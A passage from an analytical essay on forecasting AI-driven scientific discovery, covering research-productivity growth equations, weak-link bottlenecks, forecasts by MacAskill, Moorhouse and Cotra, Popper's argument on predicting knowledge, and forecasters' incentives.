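Pure mathematics may need human understanding most. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote that mathematicians are looking for ways for people to understand mathematics, not a list of answers. As a young man, Thurston proved the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the field, partly because his papers were hard to follow and partly because he had already proved the results that earn credit. He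 thought many interesting questions remained. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI will have the same effect on a larger scale. The Riemann proof gives some reason to doubt this, since mathematicians began shortening and explaining it almost at once, but few theorems are as famous.

Understanding also helps with checking predictions about the physical world. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets accurately by adding small circles to their orbits, and these good predictions helped a false theory survive for a long time. Unlike a theorem, a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous does not come with the conditions under which it holds. If nobody knows why the model works, nobody can say in advance which new molecules it will get wrong.

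How much weight someone gives to human understanding can decide whether they are an optimist or a sceptic about AI discovery, even if their view of what the machines can do stays the same. Suppose an AI system proves 1,000 important theorems in a year and mathematicians understand 50 of them. Someone who counts every reliable result has good reason to be an optimist, while someone who agrees with Thurston counts only the 50 that people understand and will expect progress to stay near the speed at which people learn. A sceptic whose main worry is that people cannot keep up could become an optimist after deciding that a result counts once other machines can build on it, because the AI system can use all 1,000 theorems in its next proofs whether or not anyone has read them. The choice matters less to a medical patient, who benefits from a drug that works even if no one can explain it.

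## How the parts combine into a rate of progress

Even if AI did a hundred times as much thinking as all human researchers do now, discoveries would not necessarily come a hundred times as fast. Some of the extra thinking would repeat other work, the easiest discoveries may already have been made, and experiments would still take time. Growth economists have an equation for the first two effects and a group of models for the third. Nobody has measured the equation's parameters for AI, so optimists and sceptics can both use it with different numbers.

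### The research equation

The usual form is

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β)

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, *S* is research effort, and α is a constant. Since nobody can count knowledge directly, economists usually measure *A* by total factor productivity, the part of an economy's output that its labour and capital do not explain.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only ten times as fast, because many of them find the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, the same researchers achieve only an eighth of their earlier growth rate once *A* has doubled.

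Steady growth in knowledge therefore requires rising effort. With λ = 1 and β = 3, effort must grow 3% a year for knowledge to grow 1% a year. A fixed number of researchers would keep adding to knowledge forever, but by a smaller percentage each year.

The equation leaves out two of the sceptical positions. It has no ceiling on *A*, so it cannot represent Horgan's view that the great discoveries run out. It also treats all research effort as interchangeable, which anyone who thinks machines cannot originate ideas would reject.

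### The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

Many growth models set β to zero, which means that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested this by dividing growth by research effort, a ratio called research productivity. For the American economy, it measured effort as spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the pay of highly educated workers, which estimates how many researchers the money could hire. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth nearly halved. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

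A figure for the whole economy could mislead if research on each product becomes less productive but people keep inventing new products, as they moved from steam to electricity to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues reply that research productivity for the whole economy would then have stayed level. They also studied separate fields, and for each crop they used two measures of research effort.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
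|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |

Chips have a very low β, but the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, so the effect of β soon became large. Doubling the density now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The trend can also reverse, as it did in medicine. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006.

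These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. An essay published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses corn to show why the measure matters. American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Because yields had gone from about 100 bushels to 150, the same yearly gain had shrunk from 1.5% to 1%. Ideas had therefore become harder to find if progress is measured in percentages, but not if it is measured in bushels.

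In the equation, equal effort produces equal absolute gains when β is 1. The estimate for the whole economy is far above 1, so ideas have become harder to find whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage gains. In chips, by contrast, a team of constant size would add more transistors each year than the year before.

The draft essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that many readers have misunderstood Bloom's paper. Growth continued through most of the period because effort kept rising. The question for AI is how much further effort can rise and for how long.

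### Harder ideas or less able researchers

Some of the decline may be due to changes in who does research. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that the most able people tend to become researchers first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to university.

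Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. People who leave research for other graduate jobs earn less than the researchers who stay, which suggests that researchers on the margin of leaving are less able than average. Pay is an imperfect guide to ability, because the benefits of a good idea often go to people who never employed its inventor. But Ekerdt and Wu also cite evidence from Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after it expanded doctoral places in 2002.

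Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell eightfold, or by three halvings, between the 1960s and the 2000s. A 49% fall in ability would account for about one of those halvings. The comparison is rough because the two papers measure effort differently, but it suggests that most of the decline has other causes. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that removing the ability effect makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which is equivalent to dividing β by 1.85.

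The economist Benjamin Jones proposes another explanation, usually called the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers need longer to learn them before they can add anything. Jones found that inventors are obtaining their first patent at older ages and that research teams are getting larger.

Both explanations favour the optimists. The millionth copy of an AI model is as able as the first, and a company needs to train the model only once because every copy has the same knowledge. Part of the measured β may therefore reflect limits of human careers that would not apply to AI. The rest reflects how hard the remaining discoveries are to make. Sceptics need this second part to be large, but economists have not separated the two well enough to say how large it is.

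### A hundredfold increase in effort

Suppose that β is 3, knowledge is growing by 1% a year, and AI suddenly raises research effort to a hundred times its present level and keeps it there. If *A* and *S* start at 1, *g* is the initial growth rate and *t* is the time in years, the equation gives

A^β = 1 + β g S^λ t

With λ = 1, the right-hand side after ten years is 1 + 3 × 0.01 × 100 × 10 = 31. *A* is the cube root of 31, or about 3.1, which would take 114 years to reach at the old rate of 1% a year.

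| Assumption | Initial speed-up | *A* after ten years | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort stays as it is | 1x | 1.09 | 9 |
| 100 times the effort, λ = 1 | 100x | 3.14 | 114 |
| 100 times the effort, λ = 0.75 | 32x | 2.19 | 78 |
| 100 times the effort, λ = 0.5 | 10x | 1.59 | 46 |
| 100 times the effort, but a weak link caps the speed-up at fivefold | 5x | 1.36 | 31 |

Even in the most favourable row, the speed-up fades. The first year brings 46 years of progress, but the second adds only 19. By the end of the decade, growth has fallen from a hundred times the old rate to about three times. Optimists and sceptics could therefore describe the same curve very differently because they are looking at different years.

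They could also disagree about units. Today's number of researchers would need 1,000 years to do the work that the AI does in these ten. "A thousand years of research in a decade" and "a century of progress in a decade" can therefore describe the same result.

If λ is 1, each further doubling of effort, once effort is already high, adds about 23 years of progress over the decade. Going from a hundred times today's effort to a thousand times raises the decade's total from 114 years of progress to 190, which is a large gain but far less than tenfold.

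The value β = 3 is close to the estimates for the American economy, which were 3.4 in 2017 and 3.1 in the version Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. But the growth rate matters as much as β, because research productivity falls at β times the growth rate. In the example it falls by 3% a year, while Bloom and colleagues measured a fall of 5.3% a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase would yield only 75 years of progress with λ = 1. Applying Ekerdt and Wu's correction to the 5.3% would raise that to about 118 years.

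The choice of λ also constrains β, because both must fit the historical record. If duplication wasted much of the extra effort in the past, the difficulty of finding new ideas must have risen more slowly than the raw figures suggest. With λ = 0.5, the same history of 3% more effort and 1% growth implies a β of 1.5. The hundredfold increase would then give 61 years of progress instead of 46.

### Weak links

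The last row of the table rests on a different argument. Most growth models count researchers' work as the only input to research, but research also needs equipment, materials and time. A weak link is a step that limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production around this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

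Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied a similar idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their models, machines take over more and more tasks, including research. If the tasks can't easily substitute for one another, growth comes to depend on the essential ones that are hard to improve.

Suppose that AI cannot speed up one fifth of today's research but makes everything else go 100 times as fast. Research as a whole then goes 4.8 times as fast, by the same arithmetic as for Hebenstreit's biomedical projects, and the limit is 5 times however much thinking is added. Doubling the speed of the slow fifth, for instance with better instruments, would raise the limit to 10. In the worked example, this doubling would produce 46 years of progress in a decade instead of 31.

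The cap disappears if thinking can partly replace the slow steps. In another common model, output is proportional to thinking to the power 0.8 multiplied by laboratory capacity to the power 0.2. A hundredfold increase in thinking then makes research about 40 times as fast even if nobody builds another laboratory, and the ten years bring 85 years of progress. So the same hundredfold increase, with the same share for laboratories, yields about 30 years of progress or 85, depending on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

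Past data provide little evidence about which model is right. Thinking and equipment have usually grown together, so economists have never seen a field receive a hundred times as much of one without more of the other. The answer must also differ between fields, since extra thinking can replace much less of a clinical trial than of a mathematical project.

### Smith's golden age

In another essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith predicts a golden age of science over the next few decades. He expects research effort to stop being scarce, because companies can add AI researchers by building more chips and data centres. Discoveries would make the economy richer, and that wealth would pay for more discoveries. He also expects AI to remove the burden of knowledge, because it can read a whole field quickly and combine methods from fields whose human experts never meet.

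Smith allows that two things could slow progress. There may be a weak link, if people are still necessary for some essential task such as long-term conceptual thinking, although he would bet against this being true for much longer. AI may also eventually run into diminishing returns, which β represents. The worked example shows how both parts of his forecast could be true, since its first few years look like a golden age and progress is much slower in later ones. Effort would have to keep growing to prolong the fast period.

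His forecast also depends on a high λ, because he expects huge numbers of AI agents to work in parallel. He describes an OpenAI project in which thousands of agents examined how disrupting different genes affects cells in the mouse brain. The research team estimated that people would need months to a year for a comparable analysis. Each agent investigated one gene disruption, so the agents had little chance to duplicate each other's work, and λ for such a task should be close to 1. But the time estimate is the team's own, and the mechanisms the agents proposed still need to be tested in experiments.

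Agents may duplicate much more when nobody divides the work for them. In Bisht's test, ten models produced the equivalent of about 3.6 distinct hypotheses about a materials paper. If ten researchers count as 3.6, λ is about 0.56. This is a crude estimate from one brainstorming test, and a coordinator could reduce duplication by assigning each model a different direction. The two nearly identical refutations of the exponential time hypothesis also suggest that capable models tend to take the same approach.

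### MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse rely mainly on the growth of *S*. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold. This is the product of two factors: about tenfold from models that cost less to run at a given level of ability, and 2.5-fold from more computing hardware. They expect AI to match total human research effort within two decades, and possibly much sooner.

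MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, with initial growth of 1.25% a year. Research productivity then falls by 3% a year, as in the worked example, so a hundredfold increase in effort would give 78 years of progress in a decade. They calculate that effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade to give a century of progress. In their cautious scenario, effort rises fivefold every year after AI matches people, or about ten-million-fold in all, which they say would produce more than 300 years of progress.

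The growth in computing behind these figures is real, but a 25-fold increase in AI effort counts as 25 times as many researchers only if the systems can do the whole of a researcher's job. Genewein and colleagues add that nobody knows how new capabilities will depend on effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better software. Each equal step in capability might need ten times as much effective compute, or capability might grow in proportion to it.

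To allow for the need for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a century of progress would take ten times as much thinking, or a 10,000-fold increase in effort, which their cautious scenario still greatly exceeds. This allowance is adequate only if more thinking can make up for missing experiments. If a weak link caps the speed-up at fivefold, increasing effort 10,000-fold or ten-million-fold gives the same 31 years of progress. They give some reasons to expect that thinking can partly replace experiments. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, replace some with simulations, and direct people and later robots to carry out more experiments.

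They also point out that overall progress is an average over fields. They argue that enough progress in mathematics, computer science and similar fields could amount to a century's worth of progress overall, even with no advance in medicine or particle physics. If a quarter of research moved forward by 400 years and the rest stood still, the average would be 100 years. A sceptic who expects no cure for Alzheimer's disease in that decade could therefore accept their forecast. But an average can hide how much one field depends on another. A new theory of ageing, for example, is of little use to patients until a trial turns it into a treatment.

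### AI that improves AI

Everything so far treats research effort as something that grows independently of what the research discovers. If AI systems improve AI software, better software provides more and better artificial researchers, who improve the software again. For this field alone, *A* can stand for the quality of the software and *S* can rise in proportion to it. The equation then becomes

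growth rate of A = α A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller, so a fairly small difference in β can determine whether there is an explosion or a brief burst. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. With β = 1.5 and the same first doubling, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes about 23 years.

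Genewein and colleagues call the first kind of growth hyperbolic and note that it reaches infinity in a finite time. Since real systems can't do that, they expect limits of some kind to bend the curve into an S shape. But the automation of AI research has only just begun, and nobody knows when those limits will take effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even, based on estimates of how past research effort improved various kinds of software. They think such a loop would have a lot of room to improve AI software, because by one rough measure language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does.

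In their aggressive scenario, this loop raises effort about 10^14-fold in a decade instead of 10^7-fold. With their values of λ and β, the extra effort would add nearly 400 years of progress. If a weak link capped the speed-up at fivefold, the extra effort would add none, unless the better AI also found ways to speed up that step.

### Cotra's spacecraft

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on forecasting AI since 2018, expects a second loop to remove many of those weak links. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she says that by the early 2030s AI will probably outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. People could then build robots for it. She thinks that perhaps within a year or two, AI systems could run everything needed to make more of themselves, from gathering raw materials to making chips.

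She sees a good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherers'. She describes this as 10,000 years of progress, but progress was very slow for most of the past 10,000 years. If technology is now 100 times as productive as it was for hunter-gatherers, and another hundredfold increase would be an equal change, that change would amount to 460 years of progress at 1% a year. It would take 20 years of research at about 1.7 million times today's effort if β = 3 and λ = 1, or at nearly three trillion times if λ = 0.5. The first figure is within the range that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, so the claim is less extreme than it sounds, provided that robots can expand laboratories and factories fast enough.

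A more specific claim of hers is harder to support. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her as expecting "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after superhuman AI agents begin inventing. We cannot test this with the equation, because nobody knows what value of *A* such a craft needs, and Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone has tried to work out how difficult these technologies are. A one-tonne craft moving at 90% of the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as the world uses in ten weeks. AI might design such a craft quickly, and a probe could weigh much less, but sending anything large would require an industry that does not exist. Her timetable therefore depends on how quickly robots can build more robots and power stations, as well as how quickly AI can think.

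Cotra thinks the disagreement lasts partly because the two sides start from different stretches of history. Economists who expect little change look at the past 150 years, when growth in the richest countries stayed near 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, television and computers. They think new technology keeps growth from slowing, and that AI will be the next example. This fits Bloom's finding that ever more research was needed just to keep growth going.

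People who expect an explosion look at growth over the last 10,000 years. Cotra puts growth in 3000 BC at perhaps 0.1% a year, so it has accelerated greatly. On their account, better ideas produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. In the equation, *S* rose along with *A*. The figures for ancient economies are very uncertain, though both sides agree that growth accelerated in the Industrial Revolution. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to a matching increase in people. If AI and robots can make more AI and robots, higher output would again provide more researchers, and the last 150 years would be a poor guide to what follows.

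## Why discovery by AI is hard to forecast

Nobody has measured the research equation's parameters for AI, so estimates of the progress that a hundredfold increase in research effort would produce in a decade range from about 30 years' worth to more than 100. Better measurements would narrow that range, but forecasters would still disagree about what counts as a discovery, and they can't examine ideas that nobody has had yet.

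### No agreed test for a breakthrough

In April 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists had told the company its new models, o3 and o4-mini, produced useful and novel ideas. *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025), a commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, replied that "useful" and "novel" are vaguer than they seem. Anyone can reach a correct new result by combining a few known facts. Finding an interesting one is hard, and researchers judge interest partly by beauty and fashion. It is also unclear who deserves credit, because a scientist who has tried out ideas on a chatbot for months may not be able to say which ones came from the model. Jedlička also finds it increasingly difficult to tell a tool from a collaborator or a genuine discoverer.

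The RAND commentary describes two results that would be hard to dispute. An AI could predict an important new phenomenon that a laboratory then confirmed, or it could give an answer that was far beyond the ability of the researcher who asked and that went on to change a field. The commentary says neither is likely to happen soon. It says experts will probably disagree for several years about whether AI's results are groundbreaking or obvious, though success should be easiest in pure mathematics.

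This forecast did well for fifteen months. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof an AI had produced, if it held up. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians accepted the Lean check but had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript, which several found virtually unreadable. They were also arguing about credit. Buckmaster said OpenAI had offered to name him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, his collaborator at Anthropic.

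Anthropic's enzyme discovery, announced the same month, divided people even more. The company's biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 examples, which Anthropic narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern like CRISPR's next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Nobody yet knows what it does. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the work a major advancement because the AI had done it mostly on its own, while the geneticist Aaron Engelhart called the results very interesting but preliminary.

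*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports the Copenhagen group's rival claim, which makes credit unclear here also. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had used Claude extensively for his doctoral research there, said his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. If he is right, people had already found the pattern with Claude's assistance, even if none of that work reached Anthropic's agents.

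The Riemann proof in November fits RAND's forecast less well. Hardly anyone disputes that it is correct and important, and Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him. The proof comes close to being an answer beyond the ability of the person who asked for it, although it is too early to say whether it will change the field. The doubt about an early breakthrough therefore lasted about 17 months in mathematics, and it still stands in the natural sciences. The prediction about credit has held up everywhere, including in mathematics, where only Alpöge's own account shows how he and Claude divided the work.

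A forecast that AI will make "a major discovery" by 2028 is of little use because two people could disagree about whether the enzyme result fulfils it. A forecaster can avoid this by naming an event that everyone would recognise, such as a Lean-checked proof of a particular conjecture or a regulator's approval of a drug. This works for problems that have already been stated, but not for new concepts, which nobody can name in advance.

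### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought this was true of scientific knowledge in general. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
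2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no theory of history can work as theoretical physics does.
5. So the attempt to find such a theory is misguided.

Most of the argument depends on the second step, which Popper supports by arguing that we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow. To predict in 1900 exactly how Einstein would explain gravity, a physicist would have had to state general relativity, and would therefore have discovered it. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon make mass starvation inevitable. Malthus could not account for farming methods that nobody had yet invented.

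Popper conceded that this reasoning was not a logical proof, but claimed to have found one elsewhere. *Can we predict the future course of history?* summarises it as showing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. This would apply only to an AGI's forecasts of itself. A faster computer can predict what a slower one will calculate by running the same program first.

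Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's reasoning is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that we don't have yet, then we don't have it. Similarly, a professor could tell students that they won't know the answers to any exam questions they can't answer, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains such questions. The objection is correct, but it makes little difference here, because even the article considers it a good bet that people will discover things nobody now expects, and most people who argue about AI would agree.

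The article also mentions people who, at the start of the twentieth century, predicted what television would do without knowing how it would work. Popper himself accepted some predictions about society, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument therefore rules out forecasting the content of an idea that nobody has had, but not forecasting how fast discoveries will come, what research will cost, or whether someone will solve a problem that people have already stated.

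Gordon Moore predicted in 1975 that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. He was roughly right for decades, although he could not have described the transistors that engineers would invent to keep the trend going. Genewein and colleagues similarly estimate that better hardware and software will divide the computing cost of a fixed AI task by at least four each year, or by about a million over ten years. NPR put the cost of OpenAI's 88-hour Navier–Stokes run at $6 million to $10 million. If the trend lasted a decade, a similar run would cost $6 to $10. Popper's argument is compatible with that price forecast, but it does mean that nobody can list in advance the new concepts such runs might produce.

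### Difficulty that nobody can see in advance

Even when forecasters can name a discovery, they have to guess how hard it will be to make. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a British scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the reactions he knew. Physicists fired particles at nuclei, and nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Each split releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei and keep the reaction going. Enrico Fermi's team had a reactor working in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark.

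The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha was too optimistic about nuclear fusion. In August 1955, as president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, he predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades, and he thought this would solve the world's energy problems for ever. Physicists already knew that fusion powers the Sun, and they had set it off in bombs, but they did not know how hard it would be to confine a gas at 100 million degrees. More than 70 years later, no power station runs on fusion. In 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

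Rutherford and Bhabha were both leading experts speaking about nuclear physics. Rutherford lacked a fact that made the problem much easier, while Bhabha knew the relevant reaction but underestimated the engineering. These two mistakes cannot show how often experts are wrong, because people remember great scientists' bad forecasts better than their good ones.

Experts can sometimes predict which problem will be solved first. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium Prize problem solved. But few expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved ten weeks later.

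It is easier to forecast how many problems AI will solve than when it will solve a particular one. If each of 1,000 problems independently has a 10% chance of being solved within a year, AI will probably solve about 100, with a likely range of 80 to 120. Tao could forecast thousands of solved conjectures without having to say which ones. But the problems are not really independent. If the next model is much better or worse than expected, the forecasts for nearly all of them will be wrong in the same direction.

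### Two rates racing each other

AI adds to research effort, but each further discovery tends to need more effort than the last. Genewein and colleagues describe these as exponential processes "racing against each other", and argue that the long-run result depends on the difference between their rates, which is hard to measure early on.

Suppose that AI makes discoveries come 10% faster each year while rising difficulty makes them come 8% slower. If *a* is the yearly gain, *d* the yearly loss and *R*(*t*) the rate of discovery after *t* years, then

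R(t) = R(0) × e^((a − d)t)

The best estimate of net growth is 2% a year, a gain of 10% minus a loss of 8%. If the gain and the loss could each be off by 2 percentage points, net growth could be anywhere from −2% (8% minus 10%) to +6% (12% minus 6%). The table gives the rate of discovery as a multiple of today's rate.

| Years from now | Net growth of −2% | Net growth of 2% | Net growth of 6% | Highest divided by lowest |
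|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 3.32 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 2.23 | 11.0 | 25 |

If the rate of discovery gains 10% a year from some causes and loses 8% a year from others, its net growth is 2% a year. Errors of 2 points in both estimates could add up to 4 points, twice the net growth, so the true figure could be anywhere from a 2% decline to 6% growth. With continuous compounding, discoveries after twenty years could be coming at two-thirds of today's rate or at 3.3 times that rate.

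Observers could not quickly tell which column described their world. In a field with about 25 notable discoveries a year, chance alone would typically change the yearly count by about five. After two years, the rates in the lowest and highest columns would differ by only 17%, or about four discoveries a year.

The extremes somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because they require both estimates to be wrong by the full amount in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, follow bell curves and stay within 2 points 95% of the time, the twenty-year factor has a 95% chance of lying between 0.85 and 2.6. The total number of discoveries is easier to predict than the final rate. Over twenty years, the extreme cases produce about 16 and 39 years' worth of discoveries at today's rate, a 2.3-fold difference, compared with a fivefold difference in the final rate.

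Genewein and colleagues point out that the rates may also change, since difficulties may grow with scale and breakthroughs may strengthen the gains. Their forecast of effective compute shows how quickly errors compound. They multiply yearly growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better software to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. Some estimates put the software factor at 6, which would double each year's growth factor and make the total about 1,000 times as large after ten years.

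Genewein and colleagues recommend using several models and revising the forecasts often. In the example, a five-year forecast is uncertain by a factor of only 1.5, so someone who updates it every year or two can still make useful plans. A forecast for 2066 would be little use even if both rates stayed constant.

### A weaker mind forecasting a stronger one

An ordinary chess player can be sure that the world champion will beat her without knowing which moves he will play. If she could predict all his moves, she could play them herself and would be as strong as he is. The standard rating system predicts the result without predicting any moves. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should on average score

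1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, or 91% with a lead of 400 and 99% with a lead of 800.

People can predict that a superintelligence would beat them at a task without being able to predict how it would do so. They may also fail to recognise a good method when they see it. When AlphaGo played move 37, professional commentators at first suspected a mistake.

Chess ratings can predict results because they are based on many earlier games, and because better players win more often at chess. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can always draw against the best player in the world. To predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, a forecaster would need to know whether more intelligence keeps improving the chance of success, as in chess, or soon stops helping, as in noughts and crosses. No superintelligence has yet worked on ageing, so there are no earlier results to base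 a forecast on.

Genewein and colleagues consider two ways around this problem. Forecasters can extrapolate from today's systems, but a superintelligence may be very different. Forecasters can also start from the theoretical limit, an ideal agent called AIXI that would achieve the best possible average score across all tasks that a computer could represent. No computer can run AIXI, but the mathematics limits how much any intelligence could learn from a given amount of data. That limit is so far above today's systems that it rules out few of the discoveries people hope for.

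People also misjudge AI systems less capable than themselves. For example, most of the predictions Kirgis's team made about their agents' engineering were wrong. Forecasters can learn from such tests as long as people can still judge the results. Later, they might ask an AGI for forecasts, but if they could not follow its reasoning, they would have to rely on its past accuracy. By Popper's argument, the AGI could not predict the content of its own future ideas either.

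### A few discoveries carry most of the value

In 1909 Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. By common estimates, fertiliser made this way now helps to feed nearly half of the world's population. Even if Malthus had known exactly how much harvests had improved in his own century, he would have had no way to predict this.

When so much of the value comes from a few discoveries, the average value of past discoveries is a poor guide to the value of future ones. Suppose that 999 discoveries in 1,000 are worth one unit each and the other is worth 10,000, so that the true average is about 11. A historian who studies a random sample of 100 discoveries can't get an average close to 11. There is a 90% chance that the sample includes none of the great discoveries, which gives an average of 1. If it includes one, the average is about 101.

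This makes it hard to predict the value of AI's next hundred discoveries, though not how many results it will produce. The total value of a much larger number of discoveries could be easier to predict. A million discoveries of the kind in the example would include 1,000 great ones, give or take about 30, and the average value of all million would be close to 11. But this estimate holds only if AI finds great discoveries as often as people have. The historical average will overestimate the value of AI's discoveries if AI mostly solves posed problems while the greatest value comes from new concepts, and underestimate it if AI can find great discoveries that people would have missed.

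### What forecasters stand to gain

Many people who forecast discovery by AI have a stake in the answer. Brockman praised the ideas of o3 and o4-mini, which are his own company's products. After Anthropic announced the enzyme system, Amodei wrote that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, and Scripps News reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards. Sceptics have a stake too. Mestre wants credit for his doctoral research, Buckmaster was competing with OpenAI, and Horgan became known for *The End of Science*.

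Knowing how cells behave does not by itself make a biologist good at predicting how fast AI will improve, and AI researchers may know little about how long a clinical trial takes. *The Weakness of the Scientific Assessments* goes further and argues that scientists cannot forecast even their own field, because they study a part of nature and have no method for studying science itself. It says they claim this ability because scientific communities have to compete. Its claim that they cannot forecast their own field is too strong, since economists measure research productivity and specialists expected the Navier–Stokes problem to be solved next.

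A forecaster's word is less informative when the forecaster has a stake in being believed, but that does not make the forecast false. Suppose a listener thinks a claim about a coming breakthrough is as likely to be true as false. A neutral expert who would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false raises the listener's confidence to 80%. A company spokesman who would make it 95% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false raises it only to 53%. The listener should give the spokesman's word very little weight, but should not treat it as evidence against the claim.

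The link between jobs and opinions is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because people who already expected AI to discover a great deal may have chosen to work on it for that reason. Some people have mixed interests. Hairer signed a statement in which 25 Fields Medal winners criticised the AI companies' goals in mathematics, and OpenAI later named him to its mathematics advisory group.

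A listener can ignore the speaker's interests when a claim comes with evidence that other people can check. The proof checker Lean, for example, tests a proof the same way no matter who paid for it. A forecast is harder to check before its date arrives, so people tend to give more weight to one that goes against the speaker's interests. In August, Anthropic doubted that Claude's methods would prove the Riemann hypothesis. It had little to gain from saying so, but it was wrong too.

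## The forecasts that exist and how they have done

People have published many forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but few of what AI will discover. Most forecasts of discoveries concern open problems in mathematics. By late November 2026, the deadlines of enough of these forecasts had passed to show that both optimists and sceptics had made mistakes.

### An expert panel's odds

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most systematic survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments were among the most accurate.

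In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered forecasting questions about science, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes. There was no separate group for mathematicians or biologists, so most of the experts were predicting discoveries outside their own field.

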